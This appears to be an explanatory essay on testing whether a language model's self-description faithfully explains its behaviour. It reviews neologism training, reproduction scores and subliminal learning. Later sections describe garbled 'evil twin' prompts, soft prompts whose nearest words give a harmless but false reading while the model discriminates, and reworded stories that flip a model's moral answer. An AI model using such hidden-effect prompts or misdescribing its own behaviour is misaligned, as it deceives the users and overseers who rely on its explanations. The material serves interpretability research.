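# When reproducing a behaviour from a model's own description counts as a faithful explanation

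## What the test claims and what faithful means

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word should come next. People can ask a model about itself, such as what it does with a certain kind of request or why it gave a certain answer. The model's reply is a *self-description*. A *reproduction test* checks a self-description by putting it into the model's instructions and measuring whether the described behaviour returns.

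Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran such a test on a made-up word. They trained a model to reply in a single sentence whenever a request ended in "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap. They then asked the model for synonyms of the word, put one in the gap instead, and counted the sentences in the replies. They call this plug-in evaluation. If the replies are short, the model's own text has had an effect, but it takes some care to say what this shows about the model.

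A model's *prompt* is the text someone gives it to work from. The model turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, the word's *embedding*, and processes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are *activations*, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers that come between the words going in and the words coming out. The arithmetic depends on the model's *parameters*, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. *Fine-tuning* is a further, shorter round of training on examples of a wanted behaviour, and it usually changes many parameters at once. Hewitt and colleagues instead froze the existing model and trained only the embedding of the new word. The single-sentence habit therefore depends on one list of numbers, and the model behaves exactly as it did before when the word is absent.

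### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

An explanation can easily be convincing or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote. It learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's decision. They worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An unfaithful explanation is more harmful in this case if it is convincing.

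Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions because they soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did.

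Self-descriptions make the problem worse because language models are good at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It attributes their plausibility partly to training that rewards coherent, helpful answers and partly to models' tendency to agree with the person asking.

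Researchers with access to a model can print every activation, but they cannot compare an explanation with the true one, because no one knows what the activations encode. Anthropic says that for this reason no one can directly check the accuracy of the descriptions produced by its own method of turning activations into text. Asking people to grade the explanations does not help either, because they can only judge plausibility, meaning whether an explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and that without such understanding people cannot write out the right answers in advance.

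A laboratory also couldn't compile one answer key and use it for every model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the right answer depends on the model's own decisions and on how they change when someone intervenes. It can therefore differ between models, and even between two stages of training the same model. Researchers can partly get round this by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, as with the made-up word. They then know what they were training for, but still not how the model carries it out.

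Everyone else has to work with proxies, a situation that Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, traces to the fact that a model's decision process is not directly observable. Proxies need assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three of them underneath the tests in use, and set them out without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
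- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more to the reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all of these fail for language models. The same model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. A missing comma can change an answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be equivalent for the model. And a model may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the input, in which case deleting the supposedly important words changes nothing.

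Different processes can produce the same short answers, so a model might give short answers when prompted with a made-up word, and again when prompted with its own description of that word, even if the description doesn't capture what the word was doing. The assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning deserves particular suspicion here, because a reproduction test makes it tempting to treat matching answers as evidence that the description is right.

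Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the explanation and the model will always differ on some inputs. If one such input were enough to make an explanation unfaithful, every explanation would fail. They ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. Anyone reporting a test result should therefore say which model and which kinds of prompt it covers.

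### Sufficient and necessary

A factor is *sufficient* for a behaviour if supplying it produces the behaviour in the given setting. It is *necessary* if removing or changing it stops the behaviour.

Fire illustrates the difference between a necessary and a sufficient condition. Oxygen is necessary for fire but not sufficient, since a room can contain oxygen without catching fire. A lit match held to dry paper is sufficient in ordinary air but not necessary, because a lighter would also work. The words "in the given setting" matter because what people call a cause depends on what is normal in that setting. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), which discusses the match and the oxygen, adds the example of a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. If a fire breaks out there, people will readily name the oxygen as its cause, though in a kitchen they would take it for granted.

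These are the causal senses of the words, which differ from the logical ones. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, note that in logic, if one thing is necessary for another, the second is sufficient for the first. A fire therefore implies that there is oxygen, but it doesn't cause the oxygen to be there, so the rule fails for causes. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) stresses that both properties are also matters of degree. A cause may produce its effect only some of the time and still be the only thing that ever produces it.

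Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, distinguish necessity from sufficiency in a way that carries over directly to testing models. For an exposure that may cause a disease, the question of necessity is whether a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. The question of sufficiency is whether a healthy person who was never exposed would have fallen ill if exposed. The two questions concern different people, and answering one does not settle the other.

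A reproduction test starts with a model that is not showing the behaviour. The tester adds the self-description and watches for the behaviour to appear, so a pass is evidence that the text is sufficient to produce it. The test does not establish whether the factor named in the text was necessary in the original case, where the behaviour had its own cause. Testing that requires removing the factor from the original case and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

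### Four claims that a pass might support

Suppose a company's assistant always answers in one sentence. Asked why, it replies: "I answer in a single sentence because I value brevity." Unknown to the person asking, the company has put an instruction in the prompt that caps the length of every reply. A tester now gives the self-description to a copy of the model without the cap, and the answers become short. There are four things that the tester might claim, each asking for more than the one before:

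1. The text steers the model.
2. The text correctly says what the model does.
3. The text names what causes the behaviour.
4. The text draws on the model's access to itself.

Passing the test shows only that the text steers the model, and even that requires comparing the same model's answers with and without the text. In the example, the text does steer the model. That doesn't show that the text is a good description, and a text that steers need not read as a description at all. An odd word with no visible connection to brevity could also shorten the answers. A true description may also fail to steer the model towards the behaviour it describes. A model might correctly say that it makes arithmetic mistakes, but putting that sentence in its prompt might lead it to check its sums.

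Checking whether a description is correct requires comparing it with the model's behaviour. If the assistant gives one sentence for factual questions but a numbered list for recipes, its description is partly wrong, however well that description works to shorten answers. One kind of test checks each statement in the description separately. Another uses the description to predict behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer makes predictions with and without the explanation, and the explanation gets credit only for the improvement. This test is more demanding than steering because the description has to inform a reader other than the model it describes.

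Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why successful reconstruction cannot replace these checks. They discuss Anthropic's method, in which one copy of a model writes a text about an activation and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. A good rebuild shows that the text held enough information to pick out the right activation. Suppose the text describes the activation as a response to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about the words, so the part about softening bad news could be false and the score might hardly change. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him, but the description doesn't include what he did that night. A reproduction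 test works on behaviour instead of activations, but it has the same gap because it also judges the text by what it can be used to reproduce.

The assistant's self-description is wrong about the cause. The assistant does answer in one sentence, and an observer who believed the description would predict the length of its answers perfectly, but the answers are short because of the company's cap, not a love of brevity. Good predictions can't expose this error as long as the cap is always there. Removing the cap would expose it, and so would keeping the cap while instructing the model to value long answers. Testing a claim about causes therefore requires changing the factor itself and as little else as possible. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age and the model's answer changes, so age made the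 difference, and an explanation that leaves it out is missing a cause of the answer. Šekrst and Geld add that any such check must be capable of proving the explanation wrong, and that the training of whatever writes the explanations must not have been able to adapt to the check.

In the strict sense, a description is *faithful* if it names what causes the model to produce the behaviour. A description that gets only the behaviour right is accurate and often useful, but not faithful.

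Claim 4 concerns where the text came from. Philosophers speak of privileged access when a person knows their own state in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to go by your face or your words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes a contrasting case. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly about their own body, but anyone in the room could have given the same answer from the thermometer.

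Researchers disagree about how much access a model must have before its reports count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan proposed a light definition, under which a report qualifies if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. The thermometer reading would meet this definition. Song and colleagues respond that the process must be more reliable than any that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. Aoki and colleagues are stricter about the outsider. They require that an observer with only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the fact, while the model can because its internal states encode it.

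*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reserves the word "introspection" for access to internal states, preferring "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for the ability to say how one would respond in a given situation. Much of what people ask models about themselves calls for the second ability. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have any access to their internal states. They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate view of that process. Mayne and colleagues interpret their own experiments as evidence that models do have some access.

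The assistant could have learned that it answers in one sentence by reading its earlier replies in the same conversation, as any user could. A reproduction test cannot detect this, because the prompt contains the same words however the writer learned what to put in it. To test for access that an outsider lacks, researchers can give a different model or a person the same visible evidence and check whether their description is as good. Song and colleagues require only that the model's way of learning the facts be better than the outsider's, so a description can draw on real access and still name the wrong cause.

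## Running the reproduction test

The single-sentence word was one of seven that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. The other six stood for long answers, short answers, heavy use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. The researchers used the same training and plug-in evaluation for all seven.

### From a new word to a description

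A new word of this kind is called a *neologism*. To teach one to Gemma, Hewitt and colleagues took questions from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests, and had a stronger language model answer them under an extra instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." Seven hundred questions with three answers each gave 2,100 examples per behaviour. The researchers then replaced the instruction with the "Give me a ___ answer" request. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make the sample answers more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely. These training examples did not include the instruction, so Gemma could not simply repeat it when asked about the word.

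The researchers copied each embedding's starting values from an existing word that they considered neutral. They used "accurate" for the three behaviours that concern length and "single" for the other four. These starting values affect the descriptions.

They asked about each word in two ways. One was to request a list of synonyms and write the start of Gemma's reply themselves ("Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for"), which pushes the model to continue the list.

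The other way was a questionnaire of twelve questions, made up of four requests in three versions each. The requests were to list synonyms, describe what such responses are like, describe the sentiment of the coming answer, and write an instruction that would cause the behaviour. One version of each request was plain, and the other two added a reason, such as "I am trying to understand your behavior." For comparison, the researchers also asked Gemma almost the same questions without the new word. They then had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, condense both sets of answers into one instruction, called the "long description" in the results below.

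### Scoring the description

The test used 100 other LIMA questions. To test a synonym, the researchers put it in the gap, as in "Give me a statement answer." To test the long description, they put Gemini's instruction in the prompt. For the behaviours about length, they counted words or sentences, and for the fourth behaviour, they calculated the percentage of words that were "like". For flattery, refusals and wrong answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro rated each reply from 1 to 10.

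A sentence count and a flattery rating are on different scales, so the researchers converted every result into the share of the *gap closed*:

gap closed = (score with the text − default score) ÷ (score in the training data − default score)

A text that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that brings the answers level with the training examples scores 100%. The score is negative if the text moves the behaviour in the wrong direction, and above 100% if it overshoots.

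The word "lack", which Gemma offered as a synonym in an early informal experiment, shows how the formula works. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default and 15.8 when the request ended in "Give me a lack answer." The training examples averaged 1.2. The word therefore changed the average by 15.8 − 42.9 = −27.1 sentences, while matching the training examples would have required a change of 1.2 − 42.9 = −41.7. Since −27.1 ÷ −41.7 is about 0.65, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap, but the answers still averaged about 13 times as many sentences as the training examples.

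A blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, reports that the researchers had hoped for a word like "concise" and considered "lack" a failure. They changed their minds only after testing it. They call such a word a *machine-only synonym* because it triggers the behaviour in models although people see no link in meaning. Gemma's own account of the new word was wrong. It introduced its list by claiming that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

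These are the results for all seven behaviours, as shares of the gap closed:

| Behaviour | Trained word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
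| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, and the synonyms did much worse. Some synonyms that look right to a person had no effect or the opposite effect. For example, "detailed" was a synonym for the trained word for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's replies slightly shorter (733 words instead of 778).

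The descriptions varied more than their 83% average suggests. The description of the "like" word closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%. With the description in the prompt, "like" made up 3.1% of the words in Gemma's answers, compared with 9.3% for the trained word. The description of wrong answers reached 127%, which partly offsets the low scores in the average. If every score is capped at 100%, the average for the descriptions falls to 78% and that for the trained words to 90%.

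The 127% is also a reason to doubt the description. The training examples came from an instruction to give factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, but Gemini's description contains no request for false statements. It is an instruction to reply with things like "a single, randomly selected word from a predefined, small list" or a random string of characters, and to avoid complete sentences. A judge rating how wrong an answer is will probably give gibberish a very high score, so the description can beat the training examples by producing a different behaviour.

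### Faults in eliciting the description

Gemini wrote the long descriptions by summarising twelve of Gemma's answers, which often disagreed. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma once replied that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is fairly close. In two other answers it promised a friendly and helpful tone, and in another it proposed playing a philosophical chatbot named Zenith. Gemini had to choose what to keep, and a good choice can make muddled answers look like a clear report. Hewitt and colleagues openly say that they meant the summary to measure how much useful information the answers contained in total. To find out whether the model can describe its own behaviour, researchers should also test each answer as the model wrote it and report how many reproduce the behaviour.

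Gemini may also have described what it saw Gemma doing instead of what Gemma reported. Gemma often used "like" in its answers about the "like" word, as in "I'm, like, responding this way, you know?", but it didn't mention in any of the twelve answers that the word turns up often. Gemini still wrote an instruction telling the model to use fillers such as "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it took this from Gemma's style. If so, even the 32% figure overstates what Gemma knows about its own behaviour, because any reader of the transcript could have spotted the habit without Gemma being aware of it.

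The answers about flattery are more mixed. One wrongly describes flattering responses as "almost robotic" and overly formal, while others state that Gemma will acknowledge the user's exceptional intellect, which both describes the flattery and compliments the user. A tester can reduce the problem by removing the displayed behaviour from the answers before the second model reads them, for example by deleting every filler "like".

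The starting values also seem to have affected Gemma's descriptions. The embedding of the "like" word began as a copy of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as its synonyms. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The single-sentence word also began as "accurate", and in one answer about it Gemma wrote, "Here's an example of an 'accurate' answer, as you requested." These replies seem to describe the starting word rather than what the training added. Repeating the training from a different starting word would show which parts of a description stay the same.

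### Later uses of the method

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used the gap-closed formula to compare neologisms with fine-tuning. They taught Mistral 7B Instruct, another small model, one word for answers under 50 words and one for answers that a schoolchild could follow. On 300 test questions, the trained words themselves, rather than descriptions of them, closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap respectively.

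The study's most useful addition for a tester is a comparison in which Park and colleagues gave the original Mistral model the instructions that had produced the training examples. These instructions closed only 94.8% and 85.7% of the gap. GPT-4o-mini had written the examples, and Mistral followed the same instructions slightly differently. Even a perfect description may therefore close less than 100% of the gap. For the schoolchild behaviour, a self-description that closed 80% would be almost as effective as the true instruction.

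Park and colleagues found another way elicitation can go wrong. When they asked Mistral to describe the schoolchild word, it sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "Poornessily". They suspect the model was trying to write the new word itself, which it had seen only in questions and never in answers. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented this by blocking the model from writing its new words.

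The method can also describe what a set of training data would teach a model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied it to *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the standard case, researchers tell one model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. A second model trained on those numbers may then start naming cats as its favourite animal, even though the numbers contain no visible reference to cats.

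Hu and colleagues trained a string of 128 embeddings, known as a *soft prompt*, instead of one new word. They put it in place of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Training adjusted only the soft prompt to make the number lists more likely, and the rest of the model stayed frozen. The researchers then asked the model to repeat its system prompt word for word, so it had to put into ordinary language an instruction that existed only as numbers.

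This often failed. The model fell back on generic text such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeated the user's request. A tester who asked only once might conclude that the soft prompt had no describable content. Hu and colleagues' remedy, which they call SALVE, is to collect many attempts and build the description one sentence at a time:

1. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial descriptions so far.
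2. Put each resulting text in the system prompt and measure how well the model then predicts 256 of the training examples.
3. Keep the best four and repeat, for up to twelve rounds.

The researchers used whichever full or partial text gave the best predictions as the final description. They ran this five times for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 descriptions named the right animal. With a description as its system prompt, the model named the right animal as its favourite 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original instruction and 4% for an empty prompt. The descriptions therefore closed about 89% of the gap between the empty prompt and the original instruction.

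The step-by-step search hardly mattered in this easy case, since picking the best of a similar number of complete attempts also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search helped more where the researchers had instilled the preference by altering the first model's activations instead of instructing it. Even there it succeeded in only 22 of 108 runs, compared with 9 for picking the best complete attempt.

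The remedy also changes what the test measures, because it uses the training data to select from as many as 768 candidates written by the model. The result is good evidence about the data but weaker evidence that the model can report what it has learned, since a tester without the training examples could not have told the good candidates from the generic ones. The descriptions can also contain invented details. One text recovered from data that taught a model to agree with its users includes a warning that the writer is "very judgmental about carbs".

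In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) instead trained a second model to write the descriptions, using pairs of soft prompts and written task instructions. Its descriptions are therefore those of an outside observer. When used as prompts, they kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Looking up the ordinary word nearest to each trained embedding is even less reliable. Kongsomjit and colleagues cite earlier work in which such readings were uninformative or even contradicted the task.

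### Explanations that another system can carry out

A related test is whether someone could reach the right answer by following an explanation. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, defines an *executable explanation* as a list of steps that each specify an operation but leave out intermediate results and the final answer. A separate system, the blind verifier, receives the steps but not the original problem. It combines a language model that interprets the steps with tools such as a calculator. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if the verifier reaches the correct answer.

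That last condition makes it a different test from Hewitt and colleagues'. Suppose a model is asked for the price of six tickets at £4 each, less a £5 discount. It forgets the discount and answers £24. When asked for its steps, it writes, "Multiply the price by the number of tickets, then subtract the discount." The verifier follows these steps and gets £19, which is correct, so the explanation passes even though it misdescribes what the model did. An accurate list of the model's steps would omit the discount, lead the verifier to £24 and fail. A test of faithfulness would have to compare the verifier's answer with the model's own.

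Yang's main measure partly avoids this problem. *Execution consistency* is the share of questions the model originally answered correctly that the verifier also answers correctly. For these questions, the correct answer is also the model's answer. The average was 98.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 38.5% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. The measure leaves out every question the model got wrong (76% of them on HotpotQA), where an accurate account of the model's reasoning would be most useful.

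The low HotpotQA figure can also be explained without unfaithful reasoning. Yang notes that HotpotQA questions depend on outside facts that the steps cannot contain. A verifier that lacks those facts will fail even if the steps accurately record the model's reasoning. Yang still treats these failures as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, which the test can't establish. A high score shows only that the steps are enough to reach the answer. A model could remember the answer to a well-known problem and write a valid solution afterwards.

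### What to fix before the test

A tester has to choose a measure, a baseline, a set of prompts, a number of samples and a pass mark. Each choice can turn a failure into a pass, so the tester should write them all down before anyone sees a result.

The measure should capture the described behaviour. For instance, counting sentences misses part of the effect of "lack". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that Gemma's "lack" answers had a terse tone that it didn't adopt when asked outright for a single sentence.

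Hu and colleagues' results show that two reasonable measures can give very different scores. One of the older search methods they tried produced gibberish. Used as a system prompt, the gibberish closed about 63% of the gap between an empty prompt and the true instruction in how well the model predicted the number lists, but about 5% of the gap in which animal the model named as its favourite. Another older method produced a text for the owl data that did well on prediction but expressed admiration for cats.

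The choice of average also affects the score. The model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned to give short answers sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Its mean length was 346 words, longer than the original model's 303, which gave a score of −16.5%. They also report a score of 86.9% based on its median length of 75.5 words, but this compares a median with the means of the original model and the training examples. A tester should use the same kind of average in all three places in the formula.

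Measuring answer quality also helps, since a model can produce short answers by leaving out everything useful. Park and colleagues had a second model rate each answer for accuracy and relevance, and the median rating was 9 out of 10 for every method.

The default score in the formula comes from a prompt with nothing added, but adding almost any text may have some effect. Two of Hewitt and colleagues' synonyms happen to be useful checks for this. "Give me a record answer" left Gemma at 42.8 sentences, so the form of the request does not shorten answers by itself. But "Give me an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, and "accurate" was the word this neologism started from. The first synonym on Gemma's list, "exact", closed 36%, only 9 percentage points more than "accurate".

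A better baseline is a description produced in the same way without the trained behaviour. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses one for models that find objects in images. The researchers train a few embeddings for a particular kind of image, ask the model to describe the objects it is detecting, and condense the replies into an instruction. They then repeat the process without the trained embeddings. Only the difference between the two instructions' scores counts as the embeddings' contribution, because a model that looks at the images can write a helpful instruction without them.

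The test prompts must have played no part in training the behaviour or choosing the description. This is especially important after a search like Hu and colleagues', which picks the text that scores best on certain examples. They tested the final texts on 500 other number lists and on questions about favourite animals that were unlike anything in the training data.

The wording of the request should vary as well. Hewitt and colleagues trained their words with a single sentence, "Give me a ___ answer." For five of the behaviours, the words closed an average of 101% of the gap with that sentence, but only 75% across a wider set of phrasings. Training with several phrasings raised the average across the wider set to 96%. A description tested in only one position and one wording could also work less well in others.

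Luck can strongly affect results from a small number of runs. Hu and colleagues' 18 successes out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97% for the success rate. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that scores varied by 20–28% when the researchers repeated the same training with different random starting points. They advise treating small differences on any one set of images as ties. A tester should repeat the training, the questioning and the answering, since chance affects each stage. Testing one description with a thousand questions gives a precise score for that description, but it doesn't show how often the model would produce one as good.

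Hewitt and colleagues set no pass mark. In their table, five of the seven long descriptions would pass at 75% but only four at 80%, although the average of 83% would still pass. The pass mark should therefore apply to each behaviour separately rather than to the average.

The pass mark should also account for what was achievable. The description of the word for long answers closed 39% of the gap, while the word itself closed 36%. The description therefore succeeded in reproducing what the word does, and it was the training that fell short. The trained word's own score is the fairer target for judging whether Gemma described the word correctly. Where a plain instruction for the behaviour exists, its score shows how much any text could have achieved. The pass mark also needs an upper limit, because a score like 127% means that the text has produced something other than the behaviour it was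 supposed to describe, or at least a more extreme form of it.

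## Ruling out texts that reproduce the behaviour without describing it

A text can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly even though its reader learns nothing true about the behaviour. These texts include odd single words, gibberish, and fluent English about something else.

### Machine-only synonyms

The word "lack" shortens answers in more than one model. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash for "lack" answers, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini had never been trained on the made-up word that Gemma was describing, so "lack" must already have this effect in an ordinary model.

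No one has established why it works, but one possible reason is the word's usual meaning. Gemma listed "lack" alongside "no", "absence", "zero" and "void", and its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The recipe has no quantities, eggs or sugar, so Gemma may have treated "lack" as a request for an answer with things missing. If so, people can see the link in hindsight, and "machine-only" is a slight exaggeration.

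The odd grammar of the request may also contribute. "Give me a text answer" cut Gemma's average to 17.7 sentences, close to the 15.8 for "lack". "Assertion" cut it to 13.1, but "citation" only to 37.1. Testing a few dozen random nouns would show whether "lack" is unusual, but Hewitt and colleagues report scores only for words that Gemma offered as synonyms.

The result with Gemini shows that the effect isn't limited to one small model. Both models come from Google and may have been trained on similar text, so the result doesn't show that language models in general associate "lack" with brevity. It also isn't evidence that Gemma had information about what its new word did, because "lack" would shorten Gemini's answers just as well if Gemma had suggested it by luck.

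Other self-descriptions are closer to ordinary usage. Park and colleagues prompted Mistral for synonyms of their word for short answers, and it produced "brief" and "succinct". It also produced "momentary" and "fleeting", which mean short in time. A person who saw only the last two would probably misunderstand what the word does.

### Evil twins

Models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt can be any string of tokens, including one that no person would write. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for and found garbled prompts that have nearly the same effect as ordinary ones. The main experiments used Vicuna-7B, a small chat model that is now dated, but they clearly show that a text can closely reproduce a behaviour without describing it.

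The researchers took an ordinary prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process", and had the model write 100 answers to it. They then looked for another prompt that would make those same answers as probable as possible. Statisticians call this approach *maximum likelihood*. The search tries to find the prompt p with the highest value of

log P(answer 1 | p) + log P(answer 2 | p) + … + log P(answer 100 | p)

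where P(answer | p) is the probability that the model writes that answer when its prompt is p. The search starts from arbitrary tokens or from a guess by GPT-4. At each step it estimates which replacement tokens would help most, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best.

To measure how similar two prompts are, Melamed and colleagues averaged this difference over the sampled answers:

distance = log P(answer | original prompt) − log P(answer | candidate prompt)

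The average estimates the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is zero only if every answer has the same probability under both prompts.

For the star prompt, the search produced a garbled string that includes "cation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4 from the original prompt. Given the same 100 answers, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical answer is about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's. These factors are so large because small differences at each word multiply over a long answer.

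Over 100 prompts, the twins that started from GPT-4's guess came closer to the original than the guess itself 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those that started from arbitrary tokens. A tester who ranks texts by how well they reproduce behaviour may therefore put gibberish above a sensible description. But GPT-4's guesses did have faults. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the number and adds a garden. When the researchers made the search favour natural wording, the prompts became more readable but usually further from the originals.

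Many twins also work in other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna-7B's twins to a range of models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. GPT-4 gave the top rating to Vicuna-7B's replies for 71 of the twins, Gemini Pro's for 75 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. This standard is looser than the distance, because a reply can answer a prompt without resembling the replies the prompt normally gets.

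Melamed and colleagues tested whether the twins work only because of a few recognisable words. They replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, which generally impaired the twins more than ordinary prompts. A follow-up by Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 garbled prompts of ten tokens each, which made the model Pythia-6.9B write one exact continuation. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the output.

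Of the remaining tokens, the last one mattered most, and almost any replacement for it ruined the output. Some of the others were fillers, which the researchers could swap for many unrelated tokens. Others were keywords, which only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The keywords kept some of their meaning even in gibberish. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

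Evil twins therefore have some meaning, and a reader might correctly guess the topic of the answers from a word like "stars". Still working after tokens are deleted doesn't distinguish them from normal text either, because Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61% of the tokens from ordinary prompts without changing the continuation.

### Prompt waywardness

Reading a soft prompt by replacing each of its trained embeddings with the nearest ordinary word can also give a misleading text. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed with GPT-2, a 2019 model, that a trainer can make this method produce almost any text.

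They trained soft prompts for five sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Training normally reduces only the errors on the task, but they had it reduce this sum:

errors on the task + γ × distance from the embeddings of a chosen text

The number γ sets how strongly training pulls the soft prompt towards the chosen text, and a value of 0.01 was enough. The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the tasks and included instructions for other tasks, random sentences and a line of code. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Similarly, a soft prompt that judges the sentiment of a review could read as an instruction to reverse the sentiment.

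On four of the five tasks, the nearest words had an overlap score of at least 94% with the chosen text, and the restriction lowered accuracy by no more than 2%. On the fifth task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. Khashabi and colleagues then repeated the training with texts that correctly described each task. Accuracy again fell by about 1.5% on average, so good performance was no easier to combine with a true text than with an irrelevant one.

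This *waywardness* is possible because infinitely many embeddings have the same nearest word, and the model's later layers can respond to them very differently. On film reviews, the loss in accuracy fell with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

A reproduction test would probably expose these false readings if the tester entered the words as ordinary text. The words would then have their ordinary embeddings, and an instruction about two facts is unlikely to make a model sort the news. It is a mistake to test the trained numbers and then present their nearest words as the explanation. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. Customers see the nearest words, which describe the task in harmless terms, but the numbers make the model discriminate against a minority.

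### Fluent text with hidden effects

More recent work has found that ordinary English text can strongly affect a model's answer to an unrelated question. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put an irrelevant six-sentence story before a moral question and varied only which paraphrase of each sentence of the story they used. Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability after the original story and "yes" with 99.93% probability after a reworded version.

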